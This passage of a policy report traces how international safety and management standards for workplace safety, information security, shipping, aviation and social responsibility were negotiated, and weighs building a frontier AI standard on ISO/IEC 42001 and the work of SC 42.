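The ILO published its guidelines in December 2001. It had planned for seven experts each from governments, employers and workers to settle the text at a meeting that April. The guidelines encourage companies to consult workers and to have labour and management design the safety system together. Companies declare their own conformity. At a lecture in Japan in 2000, someone asked the ILO's director for workplace safety what role outside certifiers would have. He replied that a company's own declaration was sufficient, so the draft guidelines did not define one.

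A supplier's own declaration does little to reassure a distant customer. BSI later argued that this was why companies had turned to other standards, mainly OHSAS 18001. The OHSAS Project Group surveyed certifiers around the world and counted the certificates they had issued for OHSAS 18001 and standards it considered equivalent.

| Year | Certificates |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 3,898 |
| 2004 | 11,091 |
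| 2005 | 15,185 |
| 2006 | 24,656 |
| 2007 | 31,512 |
| 2009 | 54,357 |
| 2011 | 92,302 |

The total rose almost 24-fold in eight years, but Eastern Research Group warns that the figures are not comparable from year to year, because only some surveys included the equivalent standards. Those standards made up a small share of certificates after 2005, so the near-quadrupling between 2006 and 2011 is probably more reliable. The people who counted the certificates also had an interest in a high total, but only a very large error could account for growth of this size.

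Use was uneven, with only about 600 of the 2011 certificates in the United States. Smith contrasts the spread of OHSAS 18001 with what he considers the low uptake of the ILO's guidelines. The comparison is a bit unfair, because companies that follow the ILO's guidelines get no certificate to count.

The third attempt at an ISO standard was probably in 2007, though it is harder to date than the others. ISO's *New work item proposal* (2013), a set of documents that ISO sent to its members, mentions that the ILO's governing body asked ISO in 2007 not to develop a standard on workplace safety management. The documents identify no other opponent of that attempt.

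The OHSAS Project Group, which now listed 43 participating organisations, revised its own text in the same year. The revision brought the text closer to ISO 14001 and added requirements for worker participation and consultation. BSI adopted it as a British standard.

### BSI's fourth try and the deal with the ILO

BSI made its next proposal in February 2013. Its main evidence was the certificate survey, which found companies using OHSAS 18001 or something like it in 127 countries. BSI added that ISO now had a common structure for management-system standards, and that BSI had already fitted the OHSAS text into it as a demonstration.

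According to BSI's justification study, opponents of an international workplace safety standard had objected consistently since the early 1990s, mainly because each country had its own safety regulations and considered them sufficient. BSI replied that OHSAS 18001 required companies to show that they obeyed the law, which would support those regulations, and that workplace hazards and their remedies were the same everywhere. It also noted that companies in the countries that had objected were making significant use of OHSAS 18001.

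The other long-standing complaint was that ISO's drafting groups were not tripartite. BSI called the representation of government, industry and labour a "critical issue", but said ISO had shown it could handle this when it wrote ISO 26000, its guidance on social responsibility.

The ILO wrote to ISO in February to object. ISO's secretary-general, Rob Steele, sent members the letter along with a reply. He wrote that only governments could decide on regulations, that ISO had no intention of compromising them, and that only ISO's members could decide whether it entered a new field. But the same package contained BSI's study, which said that governments could require companies to follow the standard "in lieu of creating new legislation". Unions later accused ISO of trying to privatise safety regulation, and this statement made the accusation much harder to dismiss.

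Members approved the project anyway. In August 2013 ISO and the ILO signed a memorandum of understanding, which allowed drafting to begin. *Brutish Standards* (Burrow, 2014) says that ISO had to "respect and support" the ILO's standards, and that the ILO's text would prevail in any conflict. Sharan Burrow led the International Trade Union Confederation's (ITUC) campaign against the draft, so her account is partisan. PSI (2016), a federation of public-service unions, adds that the ILO was to be an effective participant in the process. The agreement did not give the ILO a vote, so it could comment on drafts, but only national bodies could approve them.

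### The draft that lost workers

The committee held its first meeting in Britain in October 2013 and used OHSAS 18001 as its first working draft. BSI had estimated that about 30 experts could finish the standard in three years, with five meetings of five days each.

The first committee draft came out in July 2014 and received about 2,500 comments. When voting closed on 18 October, 29 national bodies had voted yes, 17 had voted no and one had abstained. Burrow reports these figures, and BSI's *Update on the latest developments of ISO 45001* gives the same totals for and against. The draft needed two-thirds approval at this stage and got 63%, so it would have passed if two of the 17 opponents had voted yes.

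Burrow's main complaint was that the draft had reduced the role of workers. The ILO had described them as "nearly invisible" in the text and said that management could now decide whether they participated. Burrow also objected that the draft no longer said employers were primarily responsible for safety. She accused ISO of promoting "behaviour-based" safety, which tries to prevent accidents by changing how workers act. Unions dislike this approach because it can blame a careless employee for an accident caused by a missing guard rail. Burrow claimed that ISO's leadership had made many of these changes itself, after the experts and the ILO had agreed on something else.

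She also reported that at most four of the 83 experts in the working group came from workers' organisations. This is probably the most damaging fact in her article, because BSI itself had called balanced representation critical.

Hugh Robertson, head of safety at Britain's Trades Union Congress, said the standards bodies wanted a product they could market and then make large sums from certifying. BSI was then charging £490 plus tax for a one-day introduction to OHSAS 18001. It had a financial interest, as it did with ISO 9000, but that is not evidence of whether the standard was good. Supporters could answer that the certificates already existed and that companies and auditors could use one ISO text instead of several.

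The committee revised the draft and issued a second version in March 2015. ISO's *Workplace safety standard takes leap forward* reported that more than 75% of the voting members approved it. Senior ILO officials then joined a committee meeting in Geneva to work through the remaining comments. In ISO's *Workplace safety standard gets expert treatment*, the ILO's deputy director-general for policy, Sandra Polaski, says the ILO took part to help make the standard consistent with international labour standards. ISO's acting secretary-general called ISO's work "an important complement" to those labour standards. At this point ISO expected to publish the standard in October 2016.

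### Defeat by two votes, then a large majority

National bodies rejected the enquiry draft in May 2016. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, reports in *Negative vote on the ISO 45001 draft standard* (2016) that 71% of the 56 P-members voted in favour, which met the two-thirds requirement. But 28% of all 58 votes were negative, which exceeded the one-quarter limit. France, Germany, Italy, Australia, Canada and the United States were among those voting no.

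These percentages fit a vote of 42 to 16. With 58 votes, the limit is 14 against, so two changed votes would have been enough, as in 2014.

PSI had campaigned for a no vote and went through the draft clause by clause. It objected that the draft did not require employers to provide free protective equipment, and did not state a right for workers to leave a job when they reasonably believed they were in serious and imminent danger. The draft mentioned safety committees only in a note and in non-binding guidance, and it allowed a company to decide which parts of its business the safety system covered without consulting its workers. PSI also argued that private auditors checking companies against ISO's definitions would create a parallel system of compliance and weaken national law.

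The committee's working group met near Toronto in June 2016 with about 3,000 comments to consider. EUROGIP's *What consequences of the negative vote on the ISO 45001 draft standard?* (2016) describes long discussions about how to define a worker and whether to state that legal requirements come first. The meeting also discussed the ILO's objections. The committee could have published the text as a lesser document, a technical report, but chose to prepare a second enquiry draft. It unanimously accepted a French resolution that the standard must suit every company, including small ones, which meant simplifying it.

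That draft passed easily in July 2017. Safety Solutions' *ISO 45001 update* (2017) reports 57 votes in favour, seven against and eight abstentions, along with about 1,600 comments. Clarion Safety Systems (2017), a maker of safety signs, reports 53 of 60 in favour, which probably covers only participating members (P-members). That would also explain why SHP's *ISO 45001* (2017) reports 88% in favour and 11% against, since 53 is 88% of 60, and seven is 11% of the 64 votes cast for or against.

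Accounts of the vote on the final draft also differ. *ISO 45001 Approved*, by the certification company DNV, gives 57 votes in favour, or 93%, while Smith gives 94%. WordDisk's *ISO 45001*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists 62 votes in favour, nine abstentions and four against (France, India, Spain and Turkey). The lower count is again consistent with counting only P-members.

| Draft and date of vote | P-members, for and against | All votes, for and against | Result |
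|---|---|---|---|
| First committee draft, October 2014 | 29–17 | Only P-members counted | Failed the two-thirds test |
| Second committee draft, June 2015 | Over 75% in favour | Only P-members counted | Passed |
| First enquiry draft, May 2016 | 40–16 (from percentages) | 42–16 (from percentages) | Failed the one-quarter test |
| Second enquiry draft, July 2017 | 53–7 (probable) | 57–7 | Passed |
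| Final draft, winter 2017–18 | 57–4 (probable) | 62–4 | Passed |

ISO published the standard on 12 March 2018. The United States, which had voted against the first enquiry draft, agreed in May to adopt it as an American national standard. EUROGIP's *The ISO 45001 standard will be published on 12 March 2018* reports that France chose not to adopt it as a national standard, so French companies can use it only as an ISO document. The OHSAS Project Group gave companies three years to move their certificates to the new standard.

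### What the opponents won

Workers feature much more prominently in the final text. The committee added a clause on worker participation to the common structure and, according to Eastern Research Group, considered it essential. In The Synergist (2018), a magazine for industrial hygienists, the chair of the US advisory group described the broad definition of "worker" as perhaps one of the most significant changes from earlier standards. The definition covers a company's own employees as well as contractors and others whose work the company controls. Top management must take overall accountability for safety risks, and the company must commit to meeting its legal obligations. The text also includes a hierarchy of controls, under which a company should try to remove a hazard before relying on lesser measures such as protective equipment.

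Much of the editing between the two enquiry drafts was more routine. DNV's *ISO 45001 ballot for 2nd draft (DIS) has commenced* lists better alignment with ISO 14001 and improved definitions among the main changes.

It is less clear whether the ILO accepted the result. Polaski's 2015 statement set out what the ILO hoped for, before the committee had finished even the first enquiry draft. Smith's account of the publication describes a consensus in the committee and among national bodies, but not an endorsement from the ILO. The 94% approval isn't evidence of one either, because the ILO had no vote. So it would be wrong to say that ISO and the ILO settled their differences and then published the standard together.

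### Authority, national law or content

Participants disagree about what caused the delay. The ILO and the unions described a dispute over which institution had authority to write the standard. BSI's study said that opponents mostly cited their own national laws. The Synergist article attributed the delay to differences between national approaches to safety and to management systems, which are partly about law and partly about what the standard should say.

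The dispute over who had authority best explains the delay from 1999 to 2013. In 2000 the ILO had a rival project and the backing of unions and international employers, and in 2007 it asked ISO to stay away. A frontier AI standard could get stuck in the same way if important governments think the decision belongs to their own AI regulators or to a treaty body. But authority doesn't explain the rejection in 1996, when employers wanted no new certification scheme from anyone. Nor can it fully explain the failed drafts, since national bodies voted them down after ISO and the ILO had made their agreement, and later approved a text over which the ILO still had no formal control.

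Differences in national law seem a weaker cause, though people cited them most often. Of the six countries that EUROGIP named as opponents in 2016, only France still voted no on the final draft, and the other five probably hadn't rewritten their safety laws in under two years. A standard that requires each company to obey local law can work under very different laws, as OHSAS 18001 already had. National law may still have affected how much countries wanted a standard, because a country with strict rules and a capable inspectorate has less to gain from one. Britain is an exception, since it has an established safety regulator but was the standard's keenest supporter.

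Disagreement about content explains the drafting period well. The share of votes in favour rose from 63% in 2014 to 72% in 2016 and 89% in 2017, as the committee rewrote the text in response to thousands of comments. National bodies have to give technical reasons for a negative vote, so some of the arguments over content were probably also about authority. But the changes in wording did win votes, and the dispute over content added relatively little time. BSI planned for three years of drafting and the committee took less than five.

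None of this explains why members voted no in 2000 and yes in 2013, when the ILO still objected and national laws still differed. The most likely reason is the spread of OHSAS 18001, a private standard, though it took 14 years to change the outcome. In 1996 employers could hope to prevent certification by keeping ISO out of the field. By 2011 there were more than 90,000 certificates, and another no vote would have left companies with a standard that certifiers had largely written for themselves. This is an inference from the timing, but it fits BTS's prediction and BSI's case to ISO's members.

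## Delays and alternatives in information security, shipping, aviation and social responsibility

In workplace safety, the most persistent opponent was a United Nations agency that believed setting the standard was its job. Britain's information security standard was opposed by a group of large countries that disliked both the text and the speed at which ISO was adopting it. For shipping and aviation, governments worked through treaty bodies instead of ISO. In social responsibility, ISO published a standard that isn't meant for certification, and some countries still voted against it.

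### Information security and the fast track

BS 7799, which BSI published in 1995, began as a code of practice. It listed controls that an organisation should consider, such as rules on who may use which systems. BSI offered it to ISO in 1996 and narrowly lost the vote. Australia and New Zealand adopted it anyway as a joint standard, replacing the references to British law with references to their own laws, and the Netherlands opened a certification scheme for it in early 1997.

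To make certification possible, BSI wrote a second part, which set requirements for the management system an organisation uses to choose and check its controls. Part 2 used "shall" for these requirements, where Part 1 had used "should" for its recommendations.

In October 1999 the British tried again, but only with Part 1. They used a fast track that skips the usual years of drafting and sends an existing text straight to a vote of national bodies. The vote took place in JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology and the parent of today's SC 42, and closed in August 2000. The next month, ITWeb's *BS7799 accepted as international information security standard* (2000) reported that the text had enough support to become ISO/IEC 17799.

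Small countries seem to have supplied much of that support. In ESJ's *Evaluating the New ISO 17799 Standard* (2005), Michael Rasmussen, an analyst at Forrester Research, says that every G7 country except Britain voted against the text. He was speaking five years later, but the resolutions of a JTC 1 meeting in Norway in November 2000 largely bear him out. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2000) lists the countries that voted on a last-minute request to suspend publication:

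- in favour: Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States;
- against: Australia, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom;
- abstaining: China, New Zealand, Portugal and Switzerland.

The request failed by seven votes to eight. Five of the six G7 countries that Rasmussen counted as opponents supported it, and the sixth, Italy, is not on the list. This vote was separate from the summer ballot, so it confirms who the opponents were but not how each voted in the summer.

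The reason given in the request was procedural. JTC 1 already had its own guidelines on managing IT security, a set of technical reports numbered 13335, and several countries had found inconsistencies between these and the British text. JTC 1 had deliberately published its guidelines as technical reports, which have a lower status than standards, because national requirements varied. Alicia Clay of NIST, the US standards institute, told the magazine CIO in *Standards für IT-Sicherheit* that many national bodies would have been happy to accept the British text as a technical report too. Rasmussen also lists objections to the content, including thin guidance on risk analysis, a bias towards large centralised organisations and conflicts with some countries' privacy laws.

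According to SC World's *ISO 17799*, critics also complained that the fast track left little opportunity to resolve conflicts with existing standards. Even the countries that wanted to publish seem to have shared this concern, since JTC 1 unanimously reminded the central office at the same meeting that it had to check fast-track texts for evident contradictions with existing standards.

ISO and IEC published the standard on 1 December 2000 and soon began a major revision, with one editor from Germany and one from Britain. The United States had tried and failed to stop the standard. NIST's *International Standard ISO/IEC 17799:2000 Code of Practice for Information Security Management* (2002) describes the US position as strongly in favour of the revision. Clay said the United States was working on the revision so that any result would be "something U.S. business can live with". She also saw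 an advantage in the standard's vagueness, since a more definitive text would have been harder to work with.

An international standard for certification took longer. By September 2001 the British had withdrawn their plan to submit Part 2, and in late 2002 NIST reported that JTC 1 had no plans for an equivalent. But organisations in Japan, India, Sweden and several other countries were already using the British Part 2, and in 2005 it became the basis of ISO/IEC 27001, as Out-Law News' *ISO 27001* reported at the launch. Auditors could certify organisations against the new standard, and the opponents got their rewritten code of practice the same year. The rewrite probably made a certifiable standard easier to accept, though the spread of British certificates may have mattered as much, as it later did in workplace safety.

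In 2000 the British government withdrew c:cure, a demanding scheme for certifying organisations against BS 7799. Silva, Hsu and colleagues (2016) interviewed 14 people connected with the scheme for *Resistance and power in a security certification scheme*. The authorities wanted c:cure to compete on technical rigour with a cheaper, internationally recognised generic certificate, but organisations resisted and the government could not force them to use c:cure. This is a discouraging precedent for hopes that the market will reward a frontier AI certificate for having especially competent auditors, because most companies will buy a cheaper certificate if customers accept it.

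### Two ferry disasters and the shipping code

On 6 March 1987 the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium after water rushed in through its bow doors. According to Vandenborn (2018), 193 of the 539 people on board died. The ship had no fundamental design fault. The public inquiry blamed both the crew and the company, which it described as "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom (IIMS, *What next as the International Safety Management Code turns 20?*).

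Britain took the matter to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The IMO already administered SOLAS, the treaty on safety of life at sea, so it could add a rule to it. Sharma (2025), in *Historical Insights into Designing International Maritime Safety Management Regulation*, traced the proposals through IMO documents from 1987 to 1994 and found much more reluctance than appears in the usual account of the *Herald*.

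The first British proposals dealt with equipment and the ship's structure. In December 1987 Britain added a draft SOLAS chapter on the role of managers ashore. It would have required each ferry company to name a person ashore responsible for monitoring safety, and its ships to carry operating manuals. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to extend the idea to all ships. But a working group decided that shipping companies differed too much for a single rule about who should be in charge of safety, and INTERTANKO, the association of independent tanker owners, doubted that any new regulation was necessary. In October 1989, over repeated British objections, the IMO adopted voluntary guidelines that left out the named person. Britain had already put the requirement into its own law.

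Then a fire broke out on another ferry, the *Scandinavian Star*. In 1991 Norway submitted the official inquiry's recommendations, which included making the IMO's guidelines compulsory and having governments verify that companies followed them. The inquiry also reported that British officials felt other countries had treated the lessons of the *Herald* as applying only to Britain.

The Nordic countries proposed a compulsory chapter the same year. They also wanted to rewrite the guidelines using material from ISO's quality standards, because many shipping companies were adopting ISO 9000 and the IMO's text looked inadequate by comparison. They took internal audits, management reviews and independent checks from ISO. By October 1991 the revised guidelines included the named person Britain had been asking for since 1987.

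Sharma concludes that the *Scandinavian Star* did more than the *Herald* to shape the final rules. The timing supports this, since proposals that had failed for three years succeeded soon after the *Scandinavian Star* fire. But the fire may not have been the only reason, because shipping companies were gaining experience of ISO 9000 in the same years and Japan had written its own voluntary code with a similar safety manager role.

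The remaining dispute was about law. In 1992 Greece and Japan, supported by other countries, argued that SOLAS regulates ships and was the wrong place for rules about private companies. Greece also doubted that a government could certify a company based in another country. This was a serious practical problem, because a ship can fly the flag of Liberia while its managers work in Athens. Frontier AI raises a similar problem, because a government may want assurance about a model whose developer keeps its offices and records abroad.

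The committee made progress by agreeing in December 1992 that the code would be voluntary for the time being, with the ultimate aim of making it compulsory in steps. The IMO adopted the International Safety Management (ISM) Code in November 1993. In May 1994, Denmark bypassed the usual committee discussion and submitted the new treaty chapter directly to a SOLAS conference, which adopted it. Transport Canada's *Domestic Vessel Regulatory Oversight Programs* explains that passenger ships, tankers, bulk carriers and some other vessels on international voyages had to comply by 1 July 1998, while other cargo ships and mobile drilling units had more time.

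The code has much stronger enforcement than an ordinary ISO standard. The country whose flag a ship flies, or an organisation acting for that country, audits both the company and the ship, which need separate certificates. Inspectors in foreign ports can check a ship's papers and detain it. During the negotiations, Germany warned that compulsory certification would lose much of its benefit without qualified auditors.

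### How aviation reused its existing rules

The Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty on civil aviation, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which puts its technical rules in annexes to the convention. From 2001, ICAO gradually added safety management rules to six annexes, which cover licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, air traffic services, accident investigation and aerodromes. Some of these rules require companies such as airlines to run safety management systems, and others require each state to have its own safety programme.

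A safety conference in 2010 recommended putting the states' duties into a new annex. ICAO cited expected growth in air traffic, rather than a particular crash, as the reason to manage risks more proactively. It split the work into two phases and reserved the first for existing rules. ICAO's *Annex 19* (2013), a self-study presentation, says this phase took less than two years. The Council, ICAO's governing body, adopted Annex 19 in February 2013, and it applied from 14 November. It was ICAO's first new annex in more than 30 years.

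ICAO staff made a table, *Where does Annex 19 first edition*, that traces each provision to its source and notes whether ICAO moved or copied it. Rules for particular sectors stayed in their old annexes, and earlier duties kept their original dates. Some content was new. According to ICAO, for example, the framework for safety management systems now covered companies that design and build aircraft. ICAO's accounts mention no organised opponent. They may leave out disputes because ICAO was describing its own success, but states had little to object to, since they had already accepted most of the rules.

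Reluctant states could also depart from Annex 19's standards, as the convention had allowed since 1944. Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to follow a standard, or considers a different rule necessary, must immediately notify ICAO of the difference. If ICAO amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules to match has 60 days to give notice or say what it plans to do. ICAO then tells all the other states. A country that exempted its smallest airports from having safety management systems, for example, would have to file this as a difference, and foreign regulators would know about the gap.

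A state that files a difference may lose foreign recognition of its aircraft certificates and pilots' licences, because Article 33 obliges other countries to recognise them only if the state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. ISO has nothing similar. A country can decline to adopt an ISO standard nationally, as France did with the one on workplace safety, and doesn't have to say which clauses it rejects.

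ICAO's voting rules also favour adoption. Its Council adopts an annex by a two-thirds vote, and the annex then takes effect unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval. In ISO, just over a quarter of the votes can defeat a draft.

The second edition came out in July 2016 but did not replace the first until November 2019, which gave states more than three years to prepare.

### Social responsibility without certificates

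ISO 26000 gives organisations guidance on how to behave responsibly towards workers, customers, communities and the environment. ANSI (2010) says that a working group with people from 99 countries and 42 outside organisations developed the standard over six years. It contains no requirements, and ISO does not intend it for certification.

Guidance suits a subject as broad as social responsibility. An auditor can check whether a factory investigates its failures, but deciding whether a company does enough for human rights involves political judgments on which countries differ. Some exporting countries also had good reason to fear certification, because large buyers could easily require a certificate from their suppliers.

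Members disagreed sharply even about guidance. *Analysis of the voting results, end of March 2009* (2009) counts 46 votes out of 69 for the committee draft, exactly two-thirds. It lists 18 countries that voted no, including the United States, China, India, Mexico, South Korea and the Netherlands, but cautions that a no vote did not necessarily mean opposition to the whole standard. NORMAPME, a small-business federation, also said no because it thought the draft didn't suit small companies. AFNOR, the French national body, defended the project in a paper summarised in *Opinions of other organizations*, arguing that an ISO standard does not override the law and that this one would not obstruct trade.

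The next draft went to all national bodies and passed in February 2010 by 60 votes to 18. ISO (2010) confirmed that it had met both approval tests. P-members backed it comfortably, by 56 votes to 15, but the overall vote was close. If two supporters had voted no instead, more than a quarter of all votes would have been negative and the draft would have failed.

The United States had switched to yes by then. Reuters Events' *After nearly a decade of wrangling, the ISO 26000 standard should be* names China, India, Russia, Vietnam, Malaysia and Turkey among the 18 opponents. India worried that richer countries would use it as a trade barrier against Indian exporters. Authoritarian governments feared that activists would use the standard to demand accountability, since it also covers state-run companies and departments. IHRB's *ISO 26000 new standard for human rights* adds that China objected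 to the influence of human rights conventions on national sovereignty and had used political channels to persuade other countries to vote no.

The final draft passed in September 2010 with 66 votes in favour, five against and 11 abstentions, including Australia's, according to Pro Bono Australia's *Social Responsibility Standard* (2010). At least 13 of the 18 opponents in February therefore did not vote against it.

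Diplomacy between governments or changes to the wording probably reduced the number of countries opposing the text from 18 to five. The decision to leave out certification doesn't explain the drop, because the February draft was already titled *Guidance on social responsibility* and certification was already excluded when 18 countries opposed the text. Leaving it out may have kept the project going until then.

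### What it took to get agreement

The table sets the four cases beside workplace safety. For shipping and aviation, the finish is the date when the rules first applied.

| Field | Start | Finish | Main opponent | Concession that ended the dispute | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | 1996, first British proposal | 2000 (ISO/IEC 17799) and 2005 (ISO/IEC 27001) | Large countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan | Guidance first, then a major revision | Certification when customers or governments require it |
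| Shipping | 1987, *Herald* disaster | 1998 (ISM Code) | Tanker owners at first, later Greece and Japan | Voluntary use first, compulsory in stages | Treaty duty, government certificates and port inspections |
| Aviation | 2010, safety conference | 2013 (Annex 19) | None known | First phase mostly limited to existing rules | Treaty duty, national law and notified differences |
| Social responsibility | About 2004 | 2010 (ISO 26000) | China and India | Guidance only, though this did not end the opposition | None |
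| Workplace safety | 1994, Canadian proposal | 2018 (ISO 45001) | Employers at first, then the ILO and unions | More protection for workers in the text | Certification when customers or governments require it |

Disasters drove the process only in shipping, and the first disaster led to guidelines that left out the clause Britain considered most important. Other governments could treat the *Herald* as a British problem until a Scandinavian ferry burned. An AI accident might have a similarly limited effect if it happened in one country and other governments blamed that country's regulator or a single careless developer. Waiting for a disaster is a terrible plan in any case, and it may not work.

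Treaty bodies were not reliably faster than ISO. Shipping took 11 years to go from the *Herald* disaster to a compulsory code, while information security went from a failed proposal to a published standard in four years. Annex 19 took about three years, but ICAO had spent the previous decade writing most of the rules. The treaty bodies did provide legal force, because governments had already joined SOLAS and the Chicago Convention and agreed on ways to amend them. Frontier AI has no comparable safety treaty with annexes that governments can extend, so anyone following the aviation route would first have to negotiate one.

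Legal force made governments more careful, and both treaty bodies had ways to soften it. The IMO let companies practise with a voluntary code for more than four years before it became mandatory for the first of them. ICAO let its members depart from a standard if they disclosed the departure. Either method could help a shared frontier AI standard, and ICAO's looks especially useful for governments that accept most of a text but have a legal objection to one clause.

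Dropping certification has a mixed record of winning agreement to a standard. It helped the British get their code of practice through ISO, and the certifiable standard followed five years later. It failed in workplace safety in 2000, when BSI offered to concentrate on guidance, because the ILO and its allies objected to ISO doing the work at all. For ISO 26000, it did not resolve the fears about trade and sovereignty. The concession therefore seems to work when certification is the opponents' main objection. It is also a greater loss in frontier AI than in social responsibility, because governments and customers who can't observe a developer's internal practices need someone to check them.

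These four cases don't show how often such efforts succeed, because all four ended in a published text. Abandoned proposals leave no standard behind, so they are much harder to find.

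## The case for building on the existing ISO standard for AI

The certifiable ISO standards for quality, information security and workplace safety all began with a text that companies were already using. Supporters of working through SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, can point out that AI now has such a text in ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard SC 42 published in December 2023. Certifiers already audit companies against it, and some of the largest AI developers hold certificates. On this view, it makes sense to add what the standard lacks on frontier AI, because starting elsewhere would mean writing a second document and persuading the same countries to accept it.

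### Members and recognition

According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the subcommittee had 49 P-members and 26 observers by September 2025, about 15% more than a year earlier. Roughly a third of them were developing countries, and more than 800 experts took part. An American chairs SC 42, and experts from China, Japan, Ireland and Britain lead some of its working groups. Enterprise Singapore announced in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) that more than 35 national bodies would attend the April 2026 meeting, including those of the United States, China, Japan, Germany and France.

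This breadth is probably the best argument for SC 42. A model released in one country can help criminals attack a hospital in another that has no AI industry. The second country has little influence over the developer's own policy, but it can vote on an ISO standard. American and Chinese delegates also already work together in SC 42, so they can discuss the text of a standard without first negotiating a new forum.

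An ISO standard also has recognition that a new document would have to earn. The World Trade Organization's preference for international standards helps less with AI services than with goods, but some governments have already used ISO 42001. Rajah & Tann, a law firm, mentions a Singaporean programme to adopt the standard nationally and accredit certifiers. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that Colorado's original AI law recognised the standard as a basis for a legal defence, although the state replaced that law in 2026. The EU uses its own harmonised standards instead.

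The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, wants something similar. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), on a planned US standard for testing AI, called for global standards that are tailored to advanced general-purpose AI and consistent with the existing ISO and IEC ones. The comments don't endorse a certifiable standard, but it would be hard to meet both conditions while ignoring SC 42.

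### How SC 42 produced ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management-system standard in Tokyo in October 2019. The subcommittee approved the justification study in April 2020 and the project plan that October, and the standard was published in December 2023, just over four years after the advisory group began (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). For much of that time, the pandemic forced SC 42 to hold its plenary meetings online.

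This was much quicker than for workplace safety, perhaps partly because no other international body claimed AI as the ILO had claimed that subject. The drawback of starting early was that SC 42 approved the project two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most companies used AI for narrow jobs such as screening loan applications.

The standard uses the harmonised structure, so its requirements sit in the same seven clauses (4 to 10) as those of ISO 9001. Most of its additions are in the planning and operation clauses. An organisation must set criteria for deciding which AI risks are acceptable, assess its risks against them, and choose how to treat those that are too high. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. SC 42 published separate guidance on these impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, in May 2025.

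Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives. A control is a measure that reduces or manages a risk, such as keeping logs or testing a system before deployment.

| Objective | Controls | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | A written AI policy and regular reviews of it |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Responsibilities, and a way for staff to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Records of the data, tools, computers and people involved |
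| Impact assessment | 4 | Effects on individuals, groups and society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Design, testing, deployment, monitoring and logs |
| Data | 5 | Quality, origin and preparation |
| Information for others | 4 | User documentation, reports of harm and incident notices |
| Use of AI | 3 | Responsible use and intended purposes |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Who is responsible for what |

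An organisation doesn't have to apply all 38 controls in the annex. It compares the controls it has chosen with the annex and writes a statement of applicability, which justifies including or leaving out each one. A company that buys a chatbot and a company that trains one can therefore both hold certificates while applying very different controls.

The OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)* (2026) explains that the standard deliberately avoids specific guidance on management processes, so that organisations can combine it with other standards and their own experience. As Dhiman puts it, the standard governs how an organisation manages AI and leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. Most of the disagreement about frontier AI is over how to define unacceptable risk.

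### Who audits, and who holds a certificate

Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit every year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for the bodies that issue them. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and is meant to ensure that certifiers have people who understand AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 says the extra requirements are needed because AI presents particular difficulties in ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. Accreditation bodies can also use ISO/IEC 42006 to check certifiers.

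SC 42 agreed to put 42006 to a ballot in late 2022, so the rules for auditors arrived about a year and a half after the standard they audit against. Certifiers had begun issuing certificates by then.

Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 covering four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that its AI management system had an accredited certificate. Microsoft followed that spring with one for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Certificates like Amazon's and Microsoft's apply to products that customers buy, which makes commercial sense because those customers are the ones asking for assurance. They provide much less evidence about how a company handles a new model that only its own researchers can use.

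Even a certificate with a wide scope doesn't mean an auditor has approved the developer's risk thresholds. Few people can recognise a poor threat model or a half-hearted test, and many of them work for the developers.

### What SC 42 is working on now

SC 42's September 2025 plan lists 61 active projects, none of them specifically about frontier risk. One working group's roadmap includes a "potential AGI related topic", but places it five years or more away. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work.) That timeline looks too slow given how quickly frontier models are improving.

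But roadmaps can change quickly. The same plan reserved the number ISO/IEC 42119-8 for testing systems that keep learning after deployment, also five or more years away. By April 2026 that number belonged to a Singaporean proposal on testing generative AI. Ler (2026), in *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing*, reports that the proposal would standardise benchmarking (scoring a model on a set of tasks) and red teaming (trying to make the model misbehave). The aim is to make different testers' results reproducible and comparable.

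42119-8 could supply the test methods for frontier AI that a management-system standard has to leave out. A frontier clause could require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, and 42119-8 would describe how to run and report the tests. But the 42119-8 proposal covers generative AI in general, and a good method for red teaming a shopping assistant may not help determine whether a model can hack into a power company. Rajah & Tann's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* describes 42119-8 as an approved work item for a Technical Specification, not a full International Standard.

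Other SC 42 projects cover parts of the same ground:

- ISO/IEC TS 25568 would give guidance on risks in generative AI. Its ballot opened in October 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568*, a standards listing. A proposal form on the same subject, circulated by ISO, complained that no standard defined who was responsible for which risks when several companies build and run a system together.
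- ISO/IEC 25870 would set out what information a report of an AI incident should contain. ISO lists it as under development.
- ISO/IEC 42003 would explain how to implement 42001. MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, is contributing material on testing throughout a system's life instead of only at the end.
- ISO/IEC 25336 would help people design assessment schemes for AI systems. SC 42 agreed in October 2024 to write it with ISO's committee on conformity assessment, as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record.

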